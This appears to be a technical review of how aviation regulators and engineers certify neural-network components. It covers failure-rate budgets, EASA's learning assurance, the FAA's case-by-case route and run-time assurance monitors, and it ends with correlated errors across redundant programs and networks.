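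They also name the quantities for which such a system needs target values, including false detections per flight hour, the probability of missing a visible runway for more than a given time, and the probability that the system still marks its guidance as valid when the error exceeds a given size. But their fault trees contain no probabilities, so the study does not divide a failure budget among the parts.

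### How a tracker turns common errors into rare failures

The tracker makes modest error rates on single images tolerable. It starts following a runway only after several detections in a row and drops it only after several misses in a row. Suppose the network misses the runway on a fraction p of images, independently each time, and the tracker gives up after k consecutive misses. The chance of losing the runway at some point during N images is then about

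N × (1 − p) × pᵏ.

Balduzzi and colleagues take p = 0.1 and a five-minute track of 1,800 images. They obtain a probability of about 0.016 for k = 5 and about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ for k = 10. The second figure corresponds to roughly 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which would meet the transport-aircraft limit for a major condition, even though the network is wrong on one image in ten. The drawback is that a tracker that waits for ten misses spends up to 1.7 seconds extrapolating the position of a runway that the network no longer detects.

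A similar calculation covers false detections. If the network produces one on a fraction p of images, and the tracker needs k of them in a row within a region covering a fraction A of the image, the chance of a false track is at most (A × p)ᵏ. With p = 0.1, A = 0.01 and k = 5, this bound is 10⁻¹⁵.

Both calculations assume that errors are independent from one image to the next, but Balduzzi and colleagues found that the second network's errors stayed correlated for about three seconds, a span of more than ten images. The formula for false detections also covers only those that line up by chance. When the network mistakes a real object for a runway, the detections line up because the object stays in view. Balduzzi and colleagues expect good training data to eliminate such errors, but the false detections in their flight tests were of this kind.

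A Kalman filter smooths the estimates of the aircraft's position. It combines each new measurement with a prediction from the aircraft's previous motion, giving less weight to measurements with a large stated uncertainty. To test it, Balduzzi and colleagues drew artificial network errors from a distribution based on their measurements and ran them through the filter twenty times on each of two simulated approaches. The filter removed much of the noise and left no large outliers. Such simulations need no new images, so a manufacturer could easily repeat them on a very large number of approaches.

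### How well the developers knew the errors

The simulations are only as accurate as the error distribution they use. In this system, the second network also estimates the uncertainty of its own answer. Balduzzi and colleagues divided each actual error by the estimated standard deviation and checked whether the results followed a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On images outside the training set, the results had standard deviations between 0.51 and 0.73, so the network overestimated its uncertainty, which is safer than underestimating it. But the results departed from the bell curve mostly at the extremes, where the rare large errors that matter for a failure probability lie.

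Balduzzi and colleagues then calculated what would follow if the same averages had come from a million test images. The true mean error for each of the six numbers would lie within 0.03 estimated standard deviations of the measured one, with a probability of at most one in ten million that the bounds fail. They estimated that such a test would take 46 hours of flying with a runway in view and about six weeks of labelling by twenty people, which is affordable for an aviation project.

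The calculation also shows that the filter's assumption that errors average out to zero does not hold for the horizontal position of the vanishing point, where the mean error was 0.28 and the guaranteed range excludes zero. Smoothing reduces random errors but not a constant one. Balduzzi and colleagues also left out one runway because the network's errors there were clearly biased, most likely for lack of training data. They did so openly, to keep the example clean, but a manufacturer could leave a runway out of the budget only if it barred pilots from using the system there.

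Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the data also had gaps. When they divided the range of aircraft positions into 1,000 cells, about 700 contained images. The empty cells represented situations that are dangerous to fly, such as a steep approach far to one side of the centreline. The developers therefore knew least about the network's errors in the situations where an aircraft would most need correct guidance.

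### Flight tests

On 31 March 2021, a Cessna 182 flew eighteen approaches in Florida with the prototype aboard, some to runways that were not in the network's training data. The team switched off the check for unfamiliar images because it was not ready. On the first approach, the system began giving guidance 1.9 nautical miles out and stayed within 0.3° of the GPS track most of the way.

Several of the failures had causes that no error rate for the network would cover. The database held a slightly wrong width for one runway, which made the computed height and distance too small. The onboard computer was so slow that it ran the detector only once every 1.4 seconds, and the system briefly lost the runway in sharp turns. On two approaches with a parallel runway in view, the system failed to settle on the right one and gave no guidance because its estimated uncertainty was too high. In cruise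 it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as a runway. In the evening, FAA pilots could see a runway that the system did not detect, although the light on the last landing was well outside the intended conditions. Eighteen approaches can reveal such failures but are far too few to show how often they occur.

### Approvals so far

The traffic detector was to be the first product on the market. Daedalean developed a version called PilotEye with the American avionics maker Avidyne. In December 2021, Avidyne applied to the FAA for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing aircraft design, with EASA validating the work in parallel (Future Transport News, *Behind the Scenes*). Daedalean planned to have the system certified in 2023 at level C, the level for major failure conditions. The expected date later moved to early 2025 (Warwick, *First Cockpit Application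 of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*), and then to the end of 2025, according to sponsored content that AIN (2025) published in June. By that June, the regulators had completed two of four audits.

In August 2025 Daedalean announced that the aerospace company Destinus would buy it. AOPA, an American pilots' association, reported that Destinus planned to use Daedalean's technology in unmanned aircraft. Aerospace Testing International's *Destinus completes $225m acquisition of AI avionics firm Daedalean* (2026) reported the completion of the purchase in January 2026.

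Collins Aerospace started more modestly, with a learned component that calculates the best cruising altitude. Ford told the 2025 panel that the company had worked on it with the FAA for over a year. Collins chose this existing function to test the route to certification. Ford said that the work had "proved it could be done", but Evans reports neither the component's severity class nor a formal approval. It is unclear whether any authority has approved a learned component whose failure it classes as major or worse.

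## The view that severity should set the rigour of development

Unlike Daedalean, regulators and standards bodies mostly start by asking how severe the effect of an error could be. The answer determines how much evidence the developer must produce, but the developer does not have to show how often the software goes wrong. European and American authorities both want to extend this approach to learned components, but in different ways.

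### How severity sets the rigour for ordinary software

DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, gives no guidance on published methods that predict a program's reliability from its development record, for instance from the rate at which testers find defects. Its committee judged that the methods available at the time did not provide "results in which confidence can be placed".

Developers get a list of objectives instead, such as showing that the code agrees with the low-level requirements. The assurance level determines how many objectives apply and how many of them someone other than the author must verify.

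| Assurance level | Worst failure condition | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |

Level A has only nine more objectives than level C, but six times as many of its objectives need an independent check. The tolerable failure rate for hardware is ten thousand times lower at level A than at level C. Nobody derived one scale from the other, and the levels reflect a judgement about how much care each severity deserves.

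Some of the objectives, such as those on coverage, provide little assurance when the software is a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage. In 2021 a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, the European body that publishes ED-12C, concluded that the existing methods could not give enough confidence on their own.

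### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA's response is learning assurance. EASA defines it, much like development assurance, as planned and systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected errors, here those in a learning process. The definition adds that the learned component must meet its requirements "at a specified level of performance" and generalize well enough to unseen data. Conventional software has no real counterpart to this, since reviewers expect a program to meet each of its requirements on every input.

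Engineers usually draw the development of a system as a V. Requirements run down the left side, from the aircraft to the individual program, and tests run up the right side, each checking the requirements drawn opposite. For learned components, EASA and the committee that is writing the new industry standard add another V, which makes a W. For a network that finds runways, the work would go roughly like this:

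1. The team writes requirements for the learned component, including the conditions in which it must work and how well.
2. It collects and labels images, and divides them into sets for training, validation and testing.
3. It trains several networks and uses the validation set to choose one.
4. It checks the chosen network against the requirements on the test set.
5. It converts the network into a form that the aircraft's computer can run, and shows that the conversion has not changed its behaviour for the worse.
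6. It develops the resulting software and hardware under the existing standards, and tests them in the complete system.

The first V ends at step 4 with a trained network that will not itself run on the aircraft. Developers train it on large computers with software not approved for aircraft, and the onboard computer has far less memory and speed. They may have to round the weights to fewer digits, for example, and a small change in every weight can add up to a noticeable change in the output. EASA therefore wants them to document every such transformation. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that developers cannot check whether the onboard version is faithful to the trained network by testing one program or circuit at a time, so they have to check it after the parts are put together.

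The split also means that developers do not have to qualify the training software unless they want to claim that the training process itself reliably produces a safe network. EASA prefers them to rely on evidence about the frozen network.

### What EASA asks for

EASA set out its expectations in a Concept Paper, which reached Issue 02 in March 2024. EASA describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives. It isn't binding, but EASA can apply it to a particular project through a Certification Review Item, a document that records how the agency and a manufacturer will handle a question the rules do not settle. The table lists the main technical demands, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise them, with an example for the runway network.

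| Subject | What the developer must do | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | State the conditions in which the learned component is meant to work, within the wider domain of the whole system | Daylight, 0.3 to 2 nautical miles from the runway, paved runways 20 to 60 metres wide |
| Data | Set requirements for completeness, accuracy and correct labels, and verify the data against them | Images from every part of that domain, with the runway's corners marked in the right places |
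| Performance | Choose suitable metrics and validate the network on independent data that reflect operation | The network misses the runway in no more than 1 per cent of images |
| Generalization | Give quantifiable bounds on performance with new data | The miss rate on new images stays within a stated margin of the measured one |
| Robustness | Show stable behaviour under small disturbances and in adverse or abnormal situations | The answer barely moves with camera noise, glare or a dirty lens |

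All the other evidence depends on the operational design domain, because a test result holds only for the conditions that the test data represent. Developers can bound the domain only by conditions that somebody thought to name, such as light, distance and runway width. A scene in which a strip of snow resembles the edge of a runway may fall within all those limits. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, also criticises the lack of further guidance on how to define the domain and proposes its own framework.

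The demand for generalization bounds comes closest to a failure rate, and the two views overlap here. EASA worked on these bounds with Daedalean. A research project called Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) then looked for practical ways to produce them and to judge whether data sets are complete and representative. The views differ because EASA does not accept a good bound as sufficient. Developers must also be able to reconstruct how they made a given version of the network, from the raw images to the final weights, so that an engineer investigating a wrong answer can look for its cause.

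They must also explain the network's behaviour. Engineers, auditors and accident investigators need enough technical insight to work out and justify what it does, and pilots need timely information that helps them decide whether to trust an output. Where full insight cannot be achieved, as is usually the case with a large network, EASA expects additional safety measures to cover the remaining risk. It also expects the system to record data in flight for monitoring and accident investigation.

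### How the demands vary, and where they stop

EASA adjusts its demands on two scales. The first is the assurance level, which follows from severity as it does for ordinary software, and the second is an "AI level", which describes how much authority people give the system. At Level 1 the system assists a person who makes the decisions. At Level 2 it can act by itself under a person's oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention. EASA (2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026 that the effort should be proportionate to the risk and to how much people rely on the system.

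According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only applications in which no part of the learned component needs level A or B. The component must also have learned offline, before entering service, from examples with known answers. EASA will not lower a learned component's level merely because it is one part of a larger system. A manufacturer can sometimes get the level of an ordinary component lowered if an independent component guards against its errors.

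The ceiling would allow runway guidance shown to a pilot, which Daedalean's engineers placed at level C. It would rule out the same network steering an aircraft with no pilot, because that use would need level A, and it would also rule out GE's runway alignment system. As long as the ceiling stays, EASA will not have to decide what evidence would support a learned component where the tolerable failure rate is 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

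In June 2026 EASA published a proposal for Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, with comments due by 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge, and Level 3, which includes operations with no person present (EASA, 2026). The extension to Level 3 is in tension with the ceiling, because many uses of advanced automation in the air would probably need level A, as Daedalean's landing system does when there is no pilot.

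One proposed change would loosen the link between severity and rigour. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of the opening chapters of Issue 03, describes a "net safety benefit": if a system demonstrably makes flying safer overall, EASA could lower its required assurance level by one step. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, and the level could not drop below a set floor. Certification has traditionally given no such credit, since a functional hazard assessment covers the effects of a function's failure and not the accidents it prevents when it works. The traffic detector in the previous section is an obvious candidate, because it looks for aircraft that existing equipment cannot find. However, a lower assurance level would also mean less evidence for judging whether the system is useful.

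### From guidance to European rules

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, and its Article 108 obliges EASA to take them into account in aviation. EASA's plan for the binding rules that the Act requires, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, builds on Issue 02 of the Concept Paper.

EASA published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It covers Levels 1 and 2, and both supervised learning (from examples with known answers) and unsupervised learning (from examples without them). Reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems and generative AI are to follow, according to *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, Avionics and Testing Innovations' reprint of the agency's announcement.

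The main demands resemble those of the Concept Paper. EASA told the trade magazine Halldale, for *Navigating the Runway*, that an organisation would have to define each system's operational domain and ensure that the training, validation and test data accurately represent it. The data sets must be independent of one another and traceable to their origin. Once the system is in service, the organisation would have to track measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep records. Systems may not learn during operation for now, so any improvement must come as a controlled update. EASA also confirmed that it would limit the criticality of AI systems at first.

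Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that EASA had yet to publish its responses. The first proposal is generic and does not by itself change the rules for large aeroplanes or any other field. A second proposal is supposed to connect it to those rules. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned to issue the second proposal in 2026. In September 2026 Ryan still described it as a future step, and EASA did not include it in the list of recent work that it gave the Asian and Pacific authorities.

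### The draft industry standard

Manufacturers usually show compliance through industry standards. The one meant for learned components is ED-324, which SAE International will publish as ARP6983. A joint committee, including regulators, manufacturers and academics, has been working on it since 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides the committee showed at an FAA meeting in August 2025, explains the method as of the seventh draft.

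ARP4754 would continue to govern the system and DO-178C the software, while ED-324 would cover the steps between them, where the data shape the behaviour. Developers treat one or more trained models, together with the data processing they need to run, as a single unit called a "machine learning constituent". A constituent may contain several pieces of software and hardware, or be only part of one piece.

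The functional hazard assessment still comes first. If it calls for a level above C, the manufacturer cannot use the standard. At level C and below, the severity of the effect on the system decides which objectives the developer must meet and which records they must produce. The first edition covers only supervised learning and models that do not change in service. It would apply to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic control equipment. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the committee has not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B.

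The committee follows the software tradition on errors. Its slides describe a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified, and they reserve random failure for the hardware. Yet the same slides equate safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". If a network must find the runway in at least 99 per cent of images and finds it in 99.2 per cent, it is correct, although it is wrong on eight images in a thousand. Those misses still affect the aircraft, and a safety analyst has to account for them. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that the usual safety assessment will stay largely unchanged but will need additional considerations for machine learning, which surely include how to treat these misses.

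ED-324 is late. A first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but in October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Companion reports with worked use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027. The delay matters to EASA, which wanted the standard in time to support its own rules. Even after publication, the standard would become an accepted way to comply only when the authorities recognise it in their guidance, as they did with DO-178C.

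### The FAA's case-by-case route

The FAA began to examine machine learning around 2021 and 2022 and chose to learn from individual applications before writing general guidance. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* of 2024 sets out principles and few detailed requirements. The FAA advises manufacturers to use existing methods unless these are clearly inadequate, and to start with functions of low criticality and lower-risk operations such as drones and cargo flights. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and will consider the fixed kind first. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility must rest with the system's designers.

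When the rules do not answer a question, the FAA and the applicant use an issue paper to record the problem and agree on a way to show compliance. The first notable case is the cruising-altitude function from Collins Aerospace, mentioned in the previous section. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the function recommends an altitude to the pilot, using a compact neural network in place of a slower conventional calculation. It has assurance level D, which is for functions whose failure would have minor effects. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational design domain, details of the data and training, and test results on accuracy and reliability. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how this evidence can satisfy the rules for several types of equipment.

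The agreement shows that a route exists at the lowest level that requires any evidence. The network received no relief from the usual requirements for its level. Because Collins picked the function for its low risk, the agreement does not show how the route would extend to a function whose failure would be more serious.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has also named the characteristics it wants applicants to turn into requirements and then demonstrate on the deployed system. They include how closely the output matches the expected output, how the model behaves inside and outside its operational design domain, how sensitive the output is to changes in the input, the expected error and the confidence in that figure, and whether the data cover the whole range of valid inputs.

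Expected error and confidence are easy to mix up. Suppose a network misses the runway in 8 of 1,000 independent test images. The expected error is 0.8 per cent, but the true rate could well be as high as 1.4 per cent, so the test cannot support a requirement of 1 per cent with the usual 95 per cent confidence. If the network misses the runway in 80 of 10,000 images, the expected error is the same, but the upper limit falls to just under 1 per cent and the test supports the requirement.

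This emphasis explains the FAA's reservation about ED-324. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency is concerned that the draft concentrates on the development process when it should evaluate the finished component. EASA's reservations are more about timing and scope. A manufacturer that wants to sell on both sides of the Atlantic might therefore have to prepare two sets of evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the cost of this duplication would probably keep machine learning out of aircraft. They suggest joint pilot projects and greater use of the existing agreement under which each authority accepts the other's findings.

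The FAA's researchers express more doubt than its roadmap about how widely existing methods will apply. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on work from September 2021 to September 2024, reviewed verification methods and ways to limit risk in operation, including run-time monitors. It recommended new standards and certification processes specific to AI, and called for significant advances before such systems take on safety-critical tasks.

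### Intent, correctness and innocuity

The FAA and NASA are considering another route for software that the existing standards do not fit. It asks whether the finished product has three general properties, and leaves developers free to choose how to show that it does. Holloway defined them in 2019, and Paul and colleagues built their safety argument for the runway alignment system on them:

- Intent means that the behaviour the developers have specified is correct and complete, measured against what the people who need the system actually want.
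- Correctness means that the product does what the specification requires, in all foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity means that anything in the product that the specification does not require has no unacceptable effect.

Paul and colleagues support each property with premises that need evidence. The premises for intent concern the requirements and the training data, because the data take the place of the detailed written requirements used for ordinary software. For correctness, one team develops the network and a separate activity tests it with different data, because developers who know the test data may tune the network to them. The test runs on the trained network and again on the version in the aircraft's computer or a suitable substitute. The argument covers only the network and its input filter, and the rest of the aircraft can keep to the existing standards.

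Severity still plays a part, because the plan for showing the properties has to suit the assurance level, including how independent the checks must be. Severity also affected the design. Paul and colleagues used three cameras and networks instead of one because they assumed level A.

Paul and colleagues had the most trouble with innocuity. In an ordinary program, a reviewer can find code that no requirement calls for and either remove it or show that it is harmless. A network has no such identifiable parts. Paul and colleagues instead require developers to identify every failure condition of the network and mitigate each one through a requirement on the network or on the equipment that receives its output. They conclude that no part of the network can then have an unacceptable effect.

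That conclusion holds only if the list of failure conditions is complete. Paul and colleagues concede in a footnote that completeness is hard to prove for systems that operate in the real world, and they describe their own list for the runway system as incomplete. The argument therefore replaces uncertainty about how a network will behave with uncertainty about whether its developers have identified every failure condition. This describes the problem fairly and may help reviewers see where an argument is weak, but it does not reduce the uncertainty. Intent and correctness also depend on whether the data set represents the operating environment, and Paul and colleagues left for future work how to test this when the environment is complex.

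### Whether process evidence carries over to networks

The main objection to this approach is that the experience behind it comes from software people wrote by hand. Aviation trusts level A software partly because of its service record. The development process catches human mistakes, such as an ambiguous requirement or a wrong sign in a formula, and few errors remain when reviewers and testers have done their job.

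A neural network's errors mostly do not come from mistakes in development. A team can label every image correctly, cover the whole operational design domain, write the code without error, and still produce a network that is wrong on one image in a hundred. Reviewing the work more thoroughly, or having an independent reviewer repeat it, might correct some labels and lower the error rate a little. It will not lower the rate by a factor of a hundred, which is the difference between the tolerable rates for minor and major failure conditions. A network and a hand-written program both developed to level C may therefore differ greatly in reliability.

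The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter view. It told Halldale that regulators must certify AI to the same standards as any other system, and that "black box" systems, whose processing nobody can follow, are unsuitable for aircraft. Taken literally, this would exclude nearly all neural networks, including ones that only recommend a cruising altitude.

Defenders of the approach have a good answer to part of the objection. Both EASA and the FAA ask for measured performance as well as process. More rigorous work at higher levels makes that measurement more trustworthy, because it catches duplicate images shared between the training and test sets, mislabelled examples, and conditions that nobody sampled. On this reading, severity determines how well a developer must know the network's error rate, and a separate requirement must set how low that rate has to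 be. Process can also catch faults outside the network, such as the wrong runway width in Daedalean's database.

The remaining part of the objection is that nobody yet has a service record for networks developed under learning assurance. The reply is that nobody had one for DO-178 software when the first edition appeared in the early 1980s, and that low ceilings allow regulators to build a record where errors do limited harm. This is realistic at level C, where roughly 300,000 flight hours without a failure would support a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour with 95 per cent confidence. A hundred airliners fly that much in about a year. The record would apply only to the same network in the same conditions, unless regulators could show that the performance of one well-developed network predicts that of the next. It would also come from flights on which a pilot could notice and correct the network's mistakes,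 which is often impossible in the uses that call for level A.

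## The view that the budget belongs to the surrounding system

EASA's ceiling at level C bars learned components from functions where one undetected error could destroy an aircraft. Some engineers would allow them there without first making them more reliable. They would accept a network that makes a dangerous error about once in 10,000 flight hours, a rate that roughly 30,000 hours without such an error would support, and surround it with conventional equipment that detects the error and takes over. The strict target would then apply to the network and that equipment together. Manufacturers treat pumps and computers in much the same way, and the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic already requires them to plan for the loss of any one part.

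### Run-time assurance

Engineers call this run-time assurance because part of the protection comes from equipment that checks the function while the aircraft operates. The paper *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces the idea to the "simplex architecture" of the late 1990s, in which a simple, trustworthy controller protects the system from the errors of a complicated one. The American standards body ASTM International published F3269, a standard for drones, in 2017. ASTM intends the current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), mainly for drones too, but says it may suit some aspects of crewed aircraft.

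The standard uses the term "complex function" for anything that developers have not built to accepted aviation standards, which includes most neural networks. Four conventionally assured parts surround it, and they work in this order:

1. An input manager checks the incoming data. It discards a compass heading of 400 degrees, for example, and compares related measurements with one another.
2. A safety monitor compares the complex function's output, or the behaviour of the whole aircraft, with a trigger threshold that lies inside the limits of safe operation.
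3. If the threshold is crossed, the monitor selects a recovery function, and a switch sends that function's output to the aircraft in place of the network's.
4. The recovery function keeps the aircraft within the limits and, where possible, brings it back to a state in which the network can resume control.

If the aircraft leaves the limits anyway, the run-time assurance system has failed. Designers must therefore leave room between the threshold and the limit, and ASTM requires them to quantify every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. In the earlier landing-roll example, the aircraft drifts sideways at 2.7 metres a second. If detection, switching and correction take three seconds, the threshold must lie at least eight metres inside the runway's edge. A threshold much further in would trigger needless recoveries, so ASTM also asks designers to set an acceptable rate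 of false alarms.

The monitor does not depend on how the complex function works. ASTM's main example is a system on US Air Force F-16s that is meant to prevent collisions with the ground, and the complex function there is the pilot. The system leaves the pilot in control until impact is imminent, then flies a recovery manoeuvre and hands control back once the aircraft is clear.

Designers must also work out where the protection holds. For each recovery function they determine the set of operating conditions, D_RF, in which they can assure that it keeps the aircraft safe. For each monitor they determine the set D_M in which they can assure that it detects misbehaviour. The system's coverage is then

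D_RTA = (D_RF1 ∪ D_RF2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …),

that is, the conditions in which at least one monitor and at least one recovery function work. ASTM forbids use of the system anywhere else. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that a designer who finds a gap has to develop another monitor or recovery function, or keep the aircraft out of those conditions.

The monitor, the switch and the recovery function must meet the assurance level that the network's job would require, such as level A, although the recovery function may perform less well than the network. Taken strictly, this scheme needs no error rate for the network, because the monitor should catch any misbehaviour within its coverage. ASTM still tells designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed function. Its standard is also commercially attractive because developers could improve the network after certification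 with little new approval work, whereas learning assurance requires new evidence for each retrained network.

EASA currently gives no such credit. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report meant to inform the FAA, lists run-time monitoring tools among the sources of evidence but does not settle how to determine or adjust a learned component's criticality.

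### A taxiing controller with deliberate faults

Darren Cofer and colleagues at Collins Aerospace built such a system around a network that uses camera images to estimate how far an aircraft is from the centreline of a runway or taxiway. The GE network does a similar job. Cofer's team worked on a Boeing taxiing platform with three research partners, under a programme of DARPA, the American defence research agency.

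Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes three monitors that estimate the aircraft's sideways position without the network. The preferred one adds up velocity measurements from GPS. Another finds the painted centreline with conventional edge detection, and takes over if GPS is unavailable or has the larger error. The last adds up accelerations from inertial sensors and is used when neither of the others is available. A selector picks the monitor whose estimate has the highest confidence. A second program, the contingency manager, then compares that estimate with the safe area and issues one of three commands: normal, slow or halt.

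The slow command gives the network time to correct itself and shortens the stopping distance. It also avoids some unnecessary stops, which are hazardous because they leave the aircraft standing on a runway. A fourth monitor checks whether the current images resemble the training data, and the system uses the result to decide when the network may resume control. The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, along with proofs that the programs satisfy them.

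To simulate unexpected behaviour, the team deliberately used badly trained networks. It trained one only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. Both times the monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The demonstration shows that the switching works against a network with an obvious defect, but it does not provide a miss rate, because measuring one would take a very large number of network errors.

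The three position estimates are also less independent than they seem. The GPS monitor adds up velocities to get a change in position, so it needs a starting point, which the line-finding software resets. The inertial monitor takes its starting value from one of the other two. If the line finder mistakes the edge of a strip of snow for a line, the error could spread to both of the other estimates, and the network, which processes images of the same scene, might make the same mistake.

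### What the multiplication requires

Suppose a network produces a dangerously misleading output at a rate p of 10⁻⁴ per hour, and the monitor misses a fraction m of such outputs, one in 100,000. If the two are independent, misleading output reaches the aircraft at a rate of

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁹ per hour,

which meets the target for a catastrophic failure condition. Now suppose that some causes defeat both at once, and let β be the fraction of the network's wrong outputs that come from such causes. The rate becomes

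p × (β + (1 − β) × m).

| Wrong outputs that also defeat the monitor (β) | Undetected misleading output per hour |
|---|---|
| None | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 in 100 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

If the monitor shares one in a hundred of the network's errors, the design's failure rate is a thousand times its budget. A better monitor of the same kind would not help, because the rate would still be 10⁻⁶ even with m at zero. The designer would have to remove the shared causes or make the network itself a thousand times more reliable. The safety analysis should therefore use the fraction of the network's own errors that the monitor misses, which may be far higher than the miss rate the developer measured on other inputs.

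The backup also has a failure budget. It takes over after every alarm, real or false. If false alarms trigger it once every hundred flight hours, and losing the function would be catastrophic, it can fail on no more than one in ten million of those occasions. Making the monitor stricter so that it misses fewer errors usually causes more false alarms, which means the backup must be more reliable.

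### Shared errors in separately written programs

Software engineers once hoped to get independent failures by having several teams write the same program and taking a vote among the outputs. Knight and Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) with 27 students at two American universities. Working from the same specification, each student wrote a program that examines simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a reference program.

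Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave the right answer in more than 99.9 per cent of tests. But two or more failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four programmers, for example, had compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Programs from the two universities also shared failures with each other, so a common teacher does not explain them. Knight and Leveson thought it likely that some parts of a problem are simply harder and lead different people to the same mistakes.

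Knight and Leveson concluded that analysts who assume independence will overestimate the benefit of voting, not that voting is useless, and they warned that their result might not extend to other programs. Supporters of the method criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the criticism misrepresented their work.

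Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Of the million further tests, 429 made two or more programs fail together, compared with 115 expected. Many of the shared failures arose where the specification was difficult or ambiguous.

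Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a trio deciding by majority failed 131 times. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 never failed. By these figures, the remaining third averaged about 416 failures each, slightly more than the average single program, so the benefit depended almost entirely on which trio was picked. If the failures had been independent, the average trio would have failed less than once.

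*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, also from 2026, proposes a measure for such cases called redundancy effectiveness, the share of the gain expected under independence that voting actually delivers. On a rough version of this measure, the trios achieved about two thirds of the expected reduction in failures. But a safety budget works in powers of ten, and the trios made failures about three times rarer, when independence would have made them more than a thousand times rarer.

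These results are evidence mainly against monitors that repeat the network's task. A monitor that uses other sensors and checks something simpler, such as whether the aircraft is still on the runway, might share far fewer errors with the network, but neither experiment measured that.

### Shared errors in neural networks

A designer might use a second neural network as the monitor, or several networks that vote, as in the three-camera system. Most recent measurements of whether models make the same mistakes concern language models that answer test questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compares how similar models' mistakes are after allowing for their accuracy, and finds that the similarity grows as models become more capable. A different internal design may not be enough to prevent similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025),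 pairs of models agreed more often on the wrong answer if they were accurate, came from the same developer or shared a base architecture.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows the practical effect. When several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent, but the vote did not show which one.

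If the same pattern holds for cameras, improving a network will help less than the calculation implies. A better network has a smaller p, but β rises if the remaining errors are ones that other good networks also make. If p halves while β doubles, the result is unchanged.

The comparison with cameras is limited because a network that estimates a position can be wrong in many ways, while a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers. Two networks that err on the same image may therefore disagree, which a monitor can detect, unless something in the scene misleads both in the same way.

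Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, propose a way to measure this for object-detection networks and test it on driving-simulator images. They calculate the share of objects that at least one network gets right and the share that all of them get right. For example, if a scene has three objects and two networks both find the first, only one finds the second and neither finds the third, the scores are 2/3 and 1/3. The reliability of any voting rule must lie between the two scores, because no rule can recover an object that every network missed. The upper score therefore shows how much a design could gain from voting before anyone chooses a rule.

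A theorem bounding the correlation between two networks' errors would let an analyst assign a value to β without measuring it. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists such bounds as future work, even for simple models.

### Detectors of unfamiliar images

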